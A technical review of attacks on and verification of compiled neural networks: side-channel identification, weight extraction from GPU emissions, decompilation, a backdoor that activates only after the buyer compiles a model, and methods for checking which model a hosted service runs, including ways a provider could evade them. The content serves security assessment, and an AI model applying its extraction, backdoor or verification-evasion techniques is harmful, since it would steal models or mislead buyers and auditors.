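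These results are strong, but they do not amount to recovering a nominal model. Liu and colleagues count a convolution and the activation after it as one operator, so their labels already describe fused layers. The method also reconstructs an unknown network from operators in a database, so it can return the correct settings only if the database contains an operator that has them.

It does not observe the connections between operators either. For a network with N operators, Liu and colleagues counted N × 2^(N−1) possible graphs, which is about 22 million for the 21 operators of VGG-16. They ruled out every connection where one operator's output size did not match the next one's input size, which left 16 possible graphs for VGG-16 and 80 for ResNet-18.

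Liu and colleagues tested only CPU programs. Their findings make it plausible that kernels tuned to a layer's size also leave recognisable patterns on a GPU. However, TensorRT often uses one kernel for several different layers, which would make the patterns less specific.

### Naming networks that TensorRT compiled

In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues used TensorRT to run 15 well-known image classifiers in FP16 on a Jetson Nano, a small, inexpensive board. They recorded the electromagnetic emissions with a probe above the chip. A small neural network identified the classifier from a single recording with 99% accuracy.

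The researchers could see many of the differences by eye, without identifying individual layers. The three versions of DenseNet produced similar patterns but took different amounts of time. NASNetMobile took about as long as EfficientNetB4, but its signal often dropped almost to zero.

Horváth and colleagues made eight models of each architecture with different random weights, and used five for training and validation and three for the final test. An engine normally contains its weights, so each model presumably needed its own build. If so, the classifier had to identify architectures from builds it had never seen, despite any differences caused by timing noise.

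Other conditions were more favourable than an investigator could expect:

- The researchers used the same board for training and testing.
- A signal from the board told the oscilloscope when each run was about to start.
- They fixed the GPU's clock at 76 megahertz, about a twelfth of the board's maximum.
- The input images were only 32 × 32 pixels. The common size of 224 × 224 has 49 times as many pixels, so the same networks would need new reference recordings.

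The 900 test recordings came from only 45 models, so they are not 900 independent tests. Horváth and colleagues state that their attack is specific to this GPU and to the kernels in the TensorRT version they used, and that it does not work on architectures outside the training set.

They also took a first step towards reconstructing the architecture. They removed one layer or activation at a time from a network of three small fully connected layers and observed how the recording changed, which let them mark where each layer and each ReLU ended. The ReLUs seem to have run as separate steps, but TensorRT can fuse a ReLU into the matrix multiplication before it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether layer boundaries can be found in a heavily fused network.

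### Naming networks that ran in a framework

Other studies of naming have larger lists but did not use TensorRT.

*InferNet*, which began in 2023 under the name EZClone, uses aggregate profiles, which record totals rather than a time-ordered trace. Nvidia's older profiler, `nvprof`, reports how often each kernel ran and how long it took, along with readings such as power and temperature. Because the profile includes kernel names, it provides much more information than a typical side channel. The attacker must be able to profile the victim's program, and newer Nvidia software can restrict profiling to administrators.

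The study covers 90 candidates, but 24 networks appear twice, once in PyTorch and once in TensorFlow. In the main test, on 60 PyTorch networks, the best classifier identified every one correctly. This perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the training and test profiles came from repeated runs of the same models on the same GPU, and *InferNet* notes that repeated runs often give identical profiles.

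The tests under changed conditions are more informative:

| Change between training and test | Best accuracy, exact network | Best accuracy, family |
|---|---|---|
| Quadro RTX 8000 to Tesla T4 | 71.4% | 96.7% |
| Tesla T4 to Quadro RTX 8000 | 74.6% | 96.3% |
| PyTorch to TensorFlow | 58.2% | 91.0% |
| TensorFlow to PyTorch | 64.1% | 78.3% |

Both GPUs belong to the same generation, Turing, so a bigger change of hardware could lower the scores further. The scores also come from the best of seven classifiers, and an attacker would not know in advance which one to trust. The random forest, which was perfect in the main test, correctly classified only 42.5% of the networks when trained on Quadro profiles and tested on Tesla profiles.

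The paper says the method works on models that have undergone "extensive optimizations", but the experiment behind this claim used pruning. The researchers set half of the individual weights to zero, which normally leaves the GPU running the same kernels on matrices of the same size. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method works after layer fusion.

The classifier would need retraining for TensorRT engines. Its three most useful measurements are the running times of particular kernels for ordinary matrix multiplication, which a TensorRT engine may not use. *InferNet* also assumes that a layer's type and size determine its kernel, which may not hold from one TensorRT build to the next. The list of 60 networks includes four VGG networks both with and without batch normalisation. If TensorRT folded every normalisation, a classifier could only guess within each pair. Even if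 it identified the other 52 networks perfectly, it would average 56 correct out of 60, or about 93%.

Al Rafi and colleagues tried to identify the public pre-trained language model a developer had started from. They collected 70 pre-trained transformers and 170 fine-tuned ones, plotted the start and duration of every kernel, and trained an image classifier on the plots. The classifier identified the correct pre-trained model 90.78% of the time.

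Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and usually its last layer, but leaves most of its operations alone, so the kernels stay almost the same. This explains why a fine-tuned model inherits the fingerprint of its parent. By contrast, versions of the same architecture from different developers looked very different. Al Rafi and colleagues counted the kernels in four models that share the BERT-large architecture:

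| Developer and framework | Kernel launches | Different kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, PyTorch | 687 | 11 |
| Meta, PyTorch | 697 | 17 |
| NVIDIA, PyTorch | 987 | 11 |
| NVIDIA, TensorFlow | 4,754 | 403 |

Much of this fingerprint therefore comes from the developer's code rather than the architecture. Compiling all four models with TensorRT would replace their kernels with TensorRT's own and could make their fingerprints much more alike. Some differences might remain, since developers also choose different precisions. Al Rafi and colleagues did not test this.

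The researchers did encounter one optimising compiler, XLA, in NVIDIA's version of TensorFlow. It added an irregular stretch to the middle of the trace that hid the boundaries between layers, and they had to cut it out before classifying the rest. Around that stretch, they could still see 24 repeated groups of kernels, one for each layer of BERT-large, whereas the smaller BERT-base has 12 layers. TensorRT normally reuses its timings for identical layers, so repeated groups would probably remain visible in its engines too. The number of layers and their width determine much of a standard transformer's architecture, so even the layer count alone could be valuable.

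The accuracy figure may be too high. The researchers had 1,787 plots of 240 models, about seven for each, and set aside a fifth of the plots for testing. Unless they kept all of a model's plots in either the training set or the test set, they trained the classifier on other plots of most of the models in the test.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) showed that transformers can be distinguished using very coarse data. They read the power and temperature of an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, seven times a second for two minutes. Anyone with an ordinary user account can take these readings. In the scenario they describe, the attacker and the victim rent separate partitions of the same GPU. The partitions have their own memory and computing units but share the physical sensors.

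Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the classifier identified the model's family with 95% accuracy for language models and 91.25% for vision models. It identified settings such as the number of attention heads with 100% accuracy, but it only had to choose among values it had seen in training. On a smaller GPU, a translation model's power use rose in steps as its output grew longer, while a convolutional network drew a steady 27.5 watts.

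The researchers used their own models and public ones from Hugging Face, and their description of the set-up doesn't mention an inference engine. A reading every seventh of a second cannot show individual kernels, so fusion would not hide any information the method uses. But fusion would change the average power and speed, so reference readings from PyTorch might no longer match. The researchers also let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording, which would rarely be possible on a busy server.

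### Questions to ask about a published accuracy

The table brings together what each group tested.

| Work | Task | Access | Software that ran the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Reconstruct the layers | Memory traffic and kernel times | PyTorch | Error rate of 0.017 to 0.144 on known networks |
| Sun and colleagues | Reconstruct the layers | GPU traces | TVM | Better than earlier methods |
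| Liu and colleagues | Reconstruct from known operators | A program on the same CPU | TVM and Glow | 81.3 to 100% of operator types |
| Horváth and colleagues | Name one of 15 networks | A probe near the chip | TensorRT | 99% |
| *InferNet* | Name one of 60 networks | GPU profiler | PyTorch | 100% |
| Al Rafi and colleagues | Name one of 70 pre-trained models | Kernel times | PyTorch and TensorFlow, partly with XLA | 90.78% |
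| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Name the family | Power and temperature | No engine named | 91.25 to 95% |

Only one of these seven results comes from TensorRT, and it is about naming. The other six are a reason to test the methods on a TensorRT engine, but they are not estimates of how well the methods will work there.

**Did the training and test traces come from the same build?** If they did, the classifier may have learned details specific to that build, such as how often a particular kernel runs. A fair test includes several builds of each network and keeps all the traces of at least one build out of training. Randomly splitting a pool of traces doesn't do this, because traces from every build end up in both the training and test sets.

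**Was the network on a known list?** A classifier with 15 possible answers gives one of them even when the device runs something else. If half of the devices in an investigation run networks outside the list, a classifier with 99% accuracy on the list identifies at most 49.5% of the devices correctly. It needs a "none of these" answer, and the test needs to include networks outside the list to check whether the classifier gives that answer. The length of the list also matters, since a random guess is right once in 15 tries in the test by Horváth and colleagues and once in 60 in the main *InferNet* test.

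**Does the result transfer to another device or engine version?** Of the naming studies here, only *InferNet* reports figures for a change of GPU, and its best accuracy fell from 100% to below 75%. None of the seven works reports a test across TensorRT versions. Because the available kernels change between versions, an investigator should assume old reference traces do not transfer until a test shows otherwise.

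A network's family is easier to identify than the exact network, and fused layers are easier to recover than nominal ones. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Hu and colleagues used substitute models to create altered images meant to make a ResNet-18 misclassify them as a chosen object. The attack succeeded in 14.6 to 25.5% of cases with substitutes from unrelated families, 43% with other ResNets, and 75.9% with substitutes built from the reconstructed architecture, even though some of their layer sizes were wrong. Knowing the family alone is therefore useful to an attacker. An auditor who has to confirm that a device runs one approved model needs more, because many unapproved models would belong to the same family.

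## Judging attacks that depend on the compiled implementation

An attacker who knows a network's architecture still lacks its weights, which are usually the most expensive part to produce. The code that the compiler produces affects whether the attacker can measure the weights on a running device or read them from a compiled file. Compilation also makes a third attack possible, in which a model behaves well when its buyer tests it but badly after the buyer compiles it.

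### Recovering weights from emissions

BarraCUDA, the attack on Jetson boards running TensorRT, works because a GPU's electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers in its registers. The attacker records many runs with known inputs, guesses a weight and calculates the running total the GPU would have held in each run if the guess were right. The correct guess gives the totals that correlate best with the recordings.

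The method fails if the attacker calculates totals that the GPU never held. Horvath and colleagues therefore had to find out how TensorRT's kernels store weights and in what order they add the products. They did not have the source code, so they disassembled the compiled kernels.

For example, suppose a layer has the weights 3, −2, 5 and 1 and receives the inputs 2, 4, 1 and 3. The products are 6, −8, 5 and 3, which add up to 6. The table shows the partial sums that three kinds of kernel would compute before reaching that total.

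| Kernel | Running totals |
|---|---|
| One product at a time | 6, −2, 3, 6 |
| FP16, with two totals side by side | 6 and −8, then 11 and −5, combined at the end into 6 |
| INT8, with four products in one step | 6 |

An attacker who expects the first kernel and correctly guesses that the third weight is 5 will predict a total of 3. The FP16 kernel holds 11 and −5 at that point, so the recordings do not support the guess, even though it is correct.

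The kernel also determines how many guesses the attacker has to make. In the FP16 kernels, each new total depends on only one new weight, so the attacker can guess one weight at a time. Horvath and colleagues assumed that weights lie between −5 and 5, which leaves 35,330 possible FP16 values. An INT8 weight has only 256 possible values, but the INT8 kernels add four products in one instruction, so the attacker may have to guess four weights together. That gives 256⁴ combinations, or about 4.3 billion, so lower precision can make this attack harder.

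### What BarraCUDA recovered and at what cost

The target was a version of EfficientNetB0, an image classifier with millions of parameters, to which the researchers gave random weights.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | FP16 | INT8 |
| Layers attacked | First two convolutions | First convolution |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
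| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The researchers also spent a day or two aligning the recordings on the Jetson Nano and about a day on the Orin Nano. At six minutes per parameter, extracting 9,564 parameters would take 40 days on one GPU, and extracting five million would take 57 years. The work is easy to divide among many GPUs, and the FP16 recordings should also work for deeper layers. Horvath and colleagues did not extract a full model, which they judged to be beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

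The INT8 attack was limited to the first layer, where the input had only one channel and the researchers could guess one weight at a time. Deeper layers normally fill all four places in the instruction, which prevents this. An attacker could get around the problem by choosing inputs that set three of the four values to zero. This worked on a test network with a single fully connected layer, but the researchers did not show that it works deep inside a real network. They also did not recover the INT8 network's biases, which TensorRT kept in FP32, so each has about 4.3 billion possible values.

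Processing several images at once gave little protection. With a batch of 16, the INT8 attack needed about 500,000 recordings per weight, compared with an average of 300,000 for single images.

The attack rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker knows the architecture. Horvath and colleagues suggest getting it from earlier side-channel attacks, which may recover only the fused layers of a compiled network. That could be enough, because the weights on the device are the folded ones.
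- The attacker has a second, identical device on which to learn where each weight affects the recording.
- The attacker can open the target and place a probe close to the chip. The researchers removed the heatsinks and cooled the boards with a fan.
- The attacker knows the inputs, and for most INT8 layers can choose them.

An assessor can rule out the attack if any of these conditions clearly does not hold. For instance, a camera in a public place may meet the physical access condition, but its owner can restrict who supplies images to the network and how often.

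### What another kernel would change

These figures apply to the kernels that Horvath and colleagues analysed. Their version of TensorRT could choose kernels from cuDNN and cuBLAS, but version 11 has largely dropped those libraries. A newer engine may therefore add the products in a different order, which the attacker would have to work out again. Even rebuilding an engine under the same version can select a different tactic, so the attacker's practice engine may not match the target's. These differences make the attack harder but don't prevent it, because an attacker can try several possible orders and see which one fits the recordings.

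Tensor Cores make a bigger difference. The Jetson Nano has none, and the INT8 kernels in the experiment didn't use the Orin Nano's. In a Tensor Core kernel, 32 threads cooperate on one matrix product. Horvath and colleagues expected their techniques to apply directly to such kernels. *Kraken* (2026), which attacks them, reports that the extra parallelism adds noise and that reliable extraction requires modeling the combined emissions of all 32 threads. An assessor should not treat Tensor Cores as protection or assume that BarraCUDA's measurement counts apply to them.

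A small change to a kernel can also make the attack harder. The FP16 kernels start each total at zero and add the bias at the end. If they started at the bias instead, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which would raise the search from 16 bits to 32. The network would compute the same function apart from rounding. The change would not work in the INT8 kernels, because their totals are integers and the bias is FP32.

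### Decompiling a network executable

Someone who has the compiled file may not need a probe at all. A decompiler turns machine code back into a higher-level description, which for a neural network means its layers, their sizes and connections, and the weights. The main study is by Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, who also wrote the DeepCache paper. Their tool, BTD, works on programs for Intel-type processors in three stages:

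1. A classifier reads the machine code of each function and predicts which layer, or group of fused layers, it computes.
2. The tool runs the program once and records which function's output becomes which function's input. A meaningless image is enough, because the network executes the same functions for every input.
3. It works out the formula that each function computes, derives the layer's size from the formula and copies the weights from memory.

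Liu and colleagues tested 65 programs from eight versions of three compilers: TVM, Glow and NNFusion. They rebuilt each model from the decompiler's output, compiled it again and compared its results with those of the original program. By this test, BTD recovered 59 of the 65 correctly. All six failures were versions of ResNet-18 compiled with TVM:

| Compiler for ResNet-18 | Functions recognised | Layer sizes recovered | Weights recovered | Rebuilt model |
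|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, full optimisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | Correct |
| TVM, no optimisation | 99.79 to 100% | 92.15% | 99.37% | Correct after automatic repair |
| TVM, full optimisation | 98.15 to 99.69% | 100% | 99.37% | Wrong until repaired by hand |

Full optimisation did not prevent decompilation, since BTD recovered every Glow program and all of them were fully optimised. The more serious TVM failure came from the compiler rearranging weights in memory to suit the processor's parallel instructions. BTD's rules handled 33 of the 34 convolutions whose weights TVM had rearranged. In the other one, BTD put about 73,000 weights in the wrong order. These made up only 0.6% of the network, but the rebuilt model no longer matched the original, and the researchers needed the correct answer to repair it.

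NNFusion's programs were easier to decompile because they call a standard mathematics library. Recognising the library function reveals the type of layer, and the call passes the sizes and the location of the weights.

Liu and colleagues judged correctness by comparison with the compiled program. They did not require the layers recovered from an optimised program to match the original definition, because fusion had already changed the layers. Their tool recovers a model that behaves like the compiled one, which is enough to copy or attack it but not to prove which model file it came from.

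### Later decompilers and a correction

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, found that the training and test data for BTD's function classifier overlapped. About 58% of the TVM training data and 18% of the Glow data also appeared in the test set. They removed the overlap, retrained the classifier and counted a function as correct only if every part of its label was right. Average accuracy was then between 55 and 80%, depending on the compiler and its version, and was lower for optimised TVM programs (55 to 70%) than for unoptimised ones (61 to 80%).

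Much of this drop may come from the stricter scoring. If each of 20 possible labels is scored separately, a completely wrong answer can still score 90%, because 18 labels are correctly absent. Under that lenient scoring, the retrained classifier scored 95 to 98.5%. The later stages of BTD did better. After Li and colleagues corrected the misrecognised functions, BTD recovered every model they tested.

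Their own tool, NeuroDeX, replaces the trained classifier with a general language model applied to the decompiled code. It recognised 99.22% of functions from TVM and 97.62% from Glow, and also worked on programs for ARM processors. After error correction, some of it by hand, the recovered models matched the originals for all 88 non-quantised programs.

Quantised programs were harder to attack. On eight of them, the recovered model gave the same top label as the original for 72% of images on average. Agreement depended heavily on how TVM had chosen the scales. Every recovered model agreed with its original on at least 73% of images when the scales were calibrated on sample data, but the worst agreed on only 26.4% when TVM used one scale for the whole network. Even 26.4% is useful to an attacker, since a network trained from scratch on the same 5,000 queries reached 0.6% at best.

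A recovered model also helps with other attacks. Using one, Liu and colleagues found 151 times as many adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) in 20 minutes as they could by querying the compiled program alone. Defenders have paid more attention to theft than to adversarial attacks. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works and found that half of the defences address intellectual property. They found no defence paper on adversarial attacks, although about a third of the attack papers concern them.

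### How far this carries over to a TensorRT engine

Neither decompiler has a published test on TensorRT, so their success rates are not estimates for a plan file. Some parts of the task should be easier with a plan, because it already contains the compiled graph and the engine inspector can list its layers. Similarly, Liu and colleagues consider TVM's self-contained CPU programs harder to decompile than its GPU output, because the GPU output includes a separate library with detailed information about the model.

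Many TensorRT kernels also come ready-made, much as in the NNFusion case, so an analyst who has identified a convolution kernel once can recognise it in other engines. Layers that TensorRT compiles specially for a network would take more work to identify.

Recovering the weights is less certain, because the plan stores them in folded form, perhaps quantised, and in whatever order the chosen tactic expects. BTD's worst failure was of this kind. The decompilers also rely on tools that trace a CPU program instruction by instruction, and Liu and colleagues judged the GPU equivalents too immature or unavailable. BarraCUDA shows that TensorRT's kernels can be disassembled, but it uses the disassembly to understand the arithmetic and does not rebuild a network from an engine file.

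A cautious developer would assume that anyone who obtains a complete plan file can learn the executed structure and, with enough effort, the weights. An investigator who wants to use decompilation as evidence should first test the method on an engine built from a known model with the same precision and TensorRT version.

### Models that change when someone compiles them

A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Buyers can scan a model for backdoors before using it. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can publish a model in which the trigger has no effect until the buyer compiles it. The compiler is the official version and works as its developers intended.

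The attack exploits normally harmless rounding differences between the source model and the compiled one. On ordinary models, Chen and colleagues found that the largest difference in output ranged from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, and the labels matched on all 100 images they tried for each model.

A tiny difference can still change the result if the network has a threshold in the right place. In the earlier FP16 example, the same sum came to 2,048 or 2,050 depending on the order of addition. If the next step subtracts 2,048 and applies a ReLU, the first sum gives 0 and the second gives 2. This signal appears in only one version of the network. Later layers can respond to it as they would to any other feature, and whoever trains the network controls both the thresholds and those layers.

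Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each on an Intel processor and an Nvidia RTX 6000 GPU. The abstract reports a 100% attack success rate after compilation, but the detailed results range from 96.64% to 100%. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label about as often as expected by chance. Four backdoor detectors gave similar results for the uncompiled models and clean ones.

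Ordinary testing would not have exposed the change. On images without the trigger, the source and compiled models' predictions matched at least 99.91% of the time. The attack lowered accuracy by up to about three percentage points compared with a normally trained model, but a buyer has no such model for comparison.

There is much less evidence for TensorRT. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on only one small image classifier, with about 650,000 parameters, where it succeeded every time. They do not report whether the backdoor survived a rebuild with different tactics. If the new kernels round differently, the backdoor might disappear, or one inactive in the old engine might become active in the new one.

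An attacker can also target one combination of compiler and hardware. An attack designed for PyTorch's compiler on the GPU succeeded 99.79% of the time there. With the other two compilers on the same GPU, and with all three on the CPU, it succeeded about 10.8% of the time, which is close to chance for ten classes. Testing this model with another compiler or on the CPU would have missed the attack.

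### What the study found in popular models

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face after compiling them with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. In 31 of them, they report "natural triggers", which no one is known to have planted. They searched for images on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that rounding could change the label. They then replaced as many pixels as possible with random values while the label still changed at least 80% of the time.

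The word "trigger" makes this result sound more alarming than it is. In one published example, the search removed 25,373 pixels. If the image had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, about half of it had to stay fixed. That is far from a small sticker that works on any picture, and the attacker cannot freely choose the label. The result is closer to the label changes that Shafi and colleagues saw between TensorRT builds. It still shows that popular models have inputs on which compilation reliably changes the answer, and that someone can find them deliberately. The other 69 models may also have such inputs that the search missed.

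### Testing the compiled engine

An approval based only on the source model does not cover the program that the device will run. The assessor should repeat the acceptance tests on the final engine file, using the same GPU type and software version as the deployed device, and record the file's cryptographic hash. A test on one device's engine does not cover engines that other devices built for themselves.

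The assessor can use the source model as a reference by giving both versions the same inputs and comparing their scores as well as their labels. Differences are normally larger in FP16 and INT8 than in FP32, so the limits for an acceptable difference should come from a trusted model compiled at the same precision. An input with an unusually large difference is worth examining even if the label is right. To find where the difference grows, the assessor can compare intermediate values, preferably with TensorRT's option for marking only the tensors that remain after fusion.

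Several backdoor scans need adapting because they use gradients to calculate how the output responds to small changes in the input, and a compiled engine does not normally provide gradients. A method such as STRIP, which alters inputs and observes the outputs, could in principle run directly on the engine. Chen and colleagues ran their four detectors only on the source models, so it is unknown whether any would have detected the backdoor after compilation.

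None of these tests can prove that a model is safe. If 100 random inputs all give matching labels, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Testing more random inputs would lower that limit but would hardly ever include an attacker's trigger. The model's origin therefore matters as much as the test results, and a model from an unknown publisher warrants more suspicion than one the developer trained.

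Further training on clean data, called fine-tuning, offers partial protection. In three of the classifiers, it cut the attack's success rate from about 100% to 24.4, 18.4 and 4.8%, compared with 10, 10 and 1.1% for clean models. Fine-tuning did not remove the natural triggers. Because it changes the weights, the developer has to build a new engine, which the assessor also has to test.

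## Identifying a model or its software from its outputs

A customer who sends inputs to a hosted network normally cannot profile its kernels or open its engine file, but the labels, scores or text that come back can still reveal which hardware and software produced them. The outputs change both when the provider moves the same model to a new GPU and when it secretly substitutes a cheaper model, so a customer can mistake one for the other. To tell them apart, the customer needs to know how much the outputs vary when the model stays the same.

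### Where the idea came from

*Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* tested a few CPUs and proposed that a model's outputs can identify the hardware it runs on. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) extended the tests to 75 platforms (64 CPU and 11 GPU) in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. They ran the same image classifiers on the same inputs in TensorFlow and got up to 26 different sets of class probabilities.

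Most of these differences don't change the predicted label. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, an Intel processor gave one image a 0.98742348 probability of being a shirt and an AMD processor gave it 0.98742346. A second image was close enough to a tie for its label to change. The Intel processor returned "Shirt" with 0.50000011 and the AMD processor returned "Coat" with 0.49999996. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images.

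Each type of CPU gave the same result on every run, though several types often shared a result. No two GPUs shared a result, but 39 of the 99 GPU outputs changed from run to run, which made the GPUs harder to identify. The outputs changed because TensorFlow timed each convolution algorithm once at the start of a session and used the fastest. On a single P100 GPU, 33 sessions used six sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

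TensorRT chooses its kernels by timing them during the build, so a saved engine should give more consistent outputs than these TensorFlow sessions. Schlögl and colleagues did not test TensorRT, and they left the XLA compiler off.

Lower precision does not always make a platform easier to recognise. Across 14 CPU configurations, one classifier produced nine different outputs in FP32 but only three in FP16 and four in FP64. Layers such as ReLU and pooling can also erase differences from earlier in the network.

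### Recognising a GPU from scores

*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) presents two methods customers can use to identify the platform running a model from the model's outputs. Both require reference measurements from every candidate platform.

The first method creates border inputs. An algorithm starts with an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels until two platforms give the image different labels. The customer then sends the image to the service and needs only the label that comes back. The second method splits each score into its sign, exponent and fraction, and trains a classifier to recognise the bit patterns typical of each platform.

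The table shows the results of the second method on language models.

| What the classifier had to identify | Choices | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, number format and attention kernel, for a known model | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| GPU, format, kernel and division of work, for a known model on an SGLang server | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| Number format only, for models outside the training data | 4 | 22.7 to 60.3% | 25% |

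The classifier's 83.9% average combines perfect accuracy on every BF16 configuration with an average of only about 68% on the FP16 ones. BF16 keeps fewer digits than FP16, so its rounding differences are probably larger and easier to recognise.

The last row comes closest to the position of a customer using a proprietary model. There the method sometimes did worse than guessing, even though it had to identify only the number format. These results therefore give little reason to think that a customer could identify the GPU running a model whose weights are secret.

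For image classifiers, the scores from ten images were enough to distinguish an A100 from two older GPUs with 100% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report this accuracy on the training data because they assume the customer will send exactly the same images again. That is reasonable only if the service returns the same scores each time. A classifier trained to identify the GPU from one TensorRT engine's scores could fail if a rebuild changes those scores.

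Neither method could distinguish the two older GPUs, an RTX 8000 and an RTX 2080 Ti, which have the same compute capability. Changing the CUDA version on the RTX 8000 made no measurable difference to a ResNet-18. Batch size did make a difference, so a customer would need separate references for each common size. A provider that wants to stay anonymous can flip a few random bits in the scores before returning them.

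Some researchers later looked for inputs that exaggerate the differences. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* for the mathematics libraries that TensorFlow and PyTorch use. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD gives the example of an image that a network labels "cat" with Intel's library and "dog" with Nvidia's. Others, including Wimbauer and colleagues with their 30 reference systems, tried to identify the software from a language model's text alone.

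### Comparing text with a trusted copy

A customer who knows which model the provider promised only has to check for that model, which is easier than identifying an unknown platform. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks a language model's text by running it through a trusted copy of the model and measuring how much the text differs from the copy's predictions.

A language model produces a score ℓᵢ for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. Many servers then add random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a temperature T, and choose the token with the highest total:

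$$z_i = \ell_i + T\,g_i$$

If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. Suppose the provider returned the token t*, while the verifier's copy prefers t̂. The disagreement is

$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$$

and it is zero when the tokens match. For example, if the verifier's totals for two tokens are 12.40 and 12.37, rounding could easily have made the provider choose the second, and δ is only 0.03. A token with a total of 9.10 would give 3.30, which is hard to explain by rounding. The method limits very large values, averages the rest over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold taken from honest runs.

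The verifier needs the weights, the provider's sampling procedure and either a shared seed or a temperature of zero, which removes sampling noise. The model's owner can therefore use the method on its own servers, but an outside customer cannot use it if the weights are secret.

The table shows how well the method separated faulty from honest settings for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models in the study. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance. The values cover only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. The cache stores intermediate attention results for earlier tokens.

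| Change by the provider | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cache in FP8 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The abstract gives a value above 0.999 for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens, but that figure also covers thresholds that produce far more false alarms. When the honest baseline combined runs on different types of GPU, the simple average could not reliably detect the temperature change on this model. With matching GPUs and software on both sides, it detected this change within a few thousand tokens. A different statistic, based on the probability that the verifier's copy assigns to each token, detected the change even with the combined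 baseline. However, a provider can hide a quantised model from this statistic by adjusting the temperature.

Deciding which runs count as honest was difficult. Karvonen and colleagues ran the unmodified model in both vLLM, their reference server, and Hugging Face's software. On the tokens that the verifier's filters kept, the average disagreement was 0.06 for the Hugging Face run and 0.05 for the 4-bit model on vLLM. They decided that disagreement this large should not count as harmless noise, so they left the Hugging Face run out of the main baseline. A customer whose baseline includes only vLLM could therefore wrongly accuse an honest provider that uses Hugging Face's software.

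The same problem appeared in a test of five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's outputs were close to the BF16 reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the FP8 version it advertised. Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but both had wrapped the prompts in an older template, which probably explains much of the difference. The test used a temperature of zero, so a dishonest provider could have passed by running the full model only for requests with that setting.

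A second version of the method needs much less text, but it requires the provider to send a compressed record of the model's internal values with each answer. With that record, two tokens were enough to reach 0.985 for 4-bit weights, on the same scale as the table.

### Checking for identical bits

Any tolerance for honest noise leaves room for cheating within it. A provider could hide a message in its choice between nearly tied tokens, or process extra requests that it does not report. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, proposes removing the tolerance by recording everything that affects rounding:

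- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the deployed number format
- how the provider divides the network among GPUs
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step, plus the sequence lengths if the server mixes new prompts with requests already in progress

When these were held constant, repeated runs in unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software gave identical bits, even on different physical cards of the same type. The exceptions were some integer-quantised models whose kernels use atomic additions, in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

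The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a CPU program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs: the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In a test with 4,000 tokens, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values for the attention part of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. This required detailed knowledge of the kernels, including the order in which they add products and Nvidia's approximations for functions such as exponentials.

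If the record is complete, an honest provider always passes. Detection then depends on how many records the verifier checks. When a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. This calculation assumes that every false record changes the output bits, but some kinds of cheating don't change them. For instance, if a kernel's results don't depend on batch size, adding unreported requests to a batch leaves the bits of the reported ones unchanged, so the check would miss them.

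*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's service based on the same principle. The operator publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer. Anyone who doubts an answer can demand that other machines repeat the computation, and the operator loses a deposit if the bytes differ. All the machines must have the same GPU model and the same software, with kernels that add numbers in a fixed order.

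In the company's own tests, all 10,000 runs on H100s matched, while none matched between an A100 and an H100. If the runs were independent, the false alarm rate would be below about 0.03% (at 95% confidence), but they reused 1,000 prompts. The company did not run an altered model, so the tests don't measure how often the method would detect one. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because during development faulty memory made honest results differ until the team turned on error correction.

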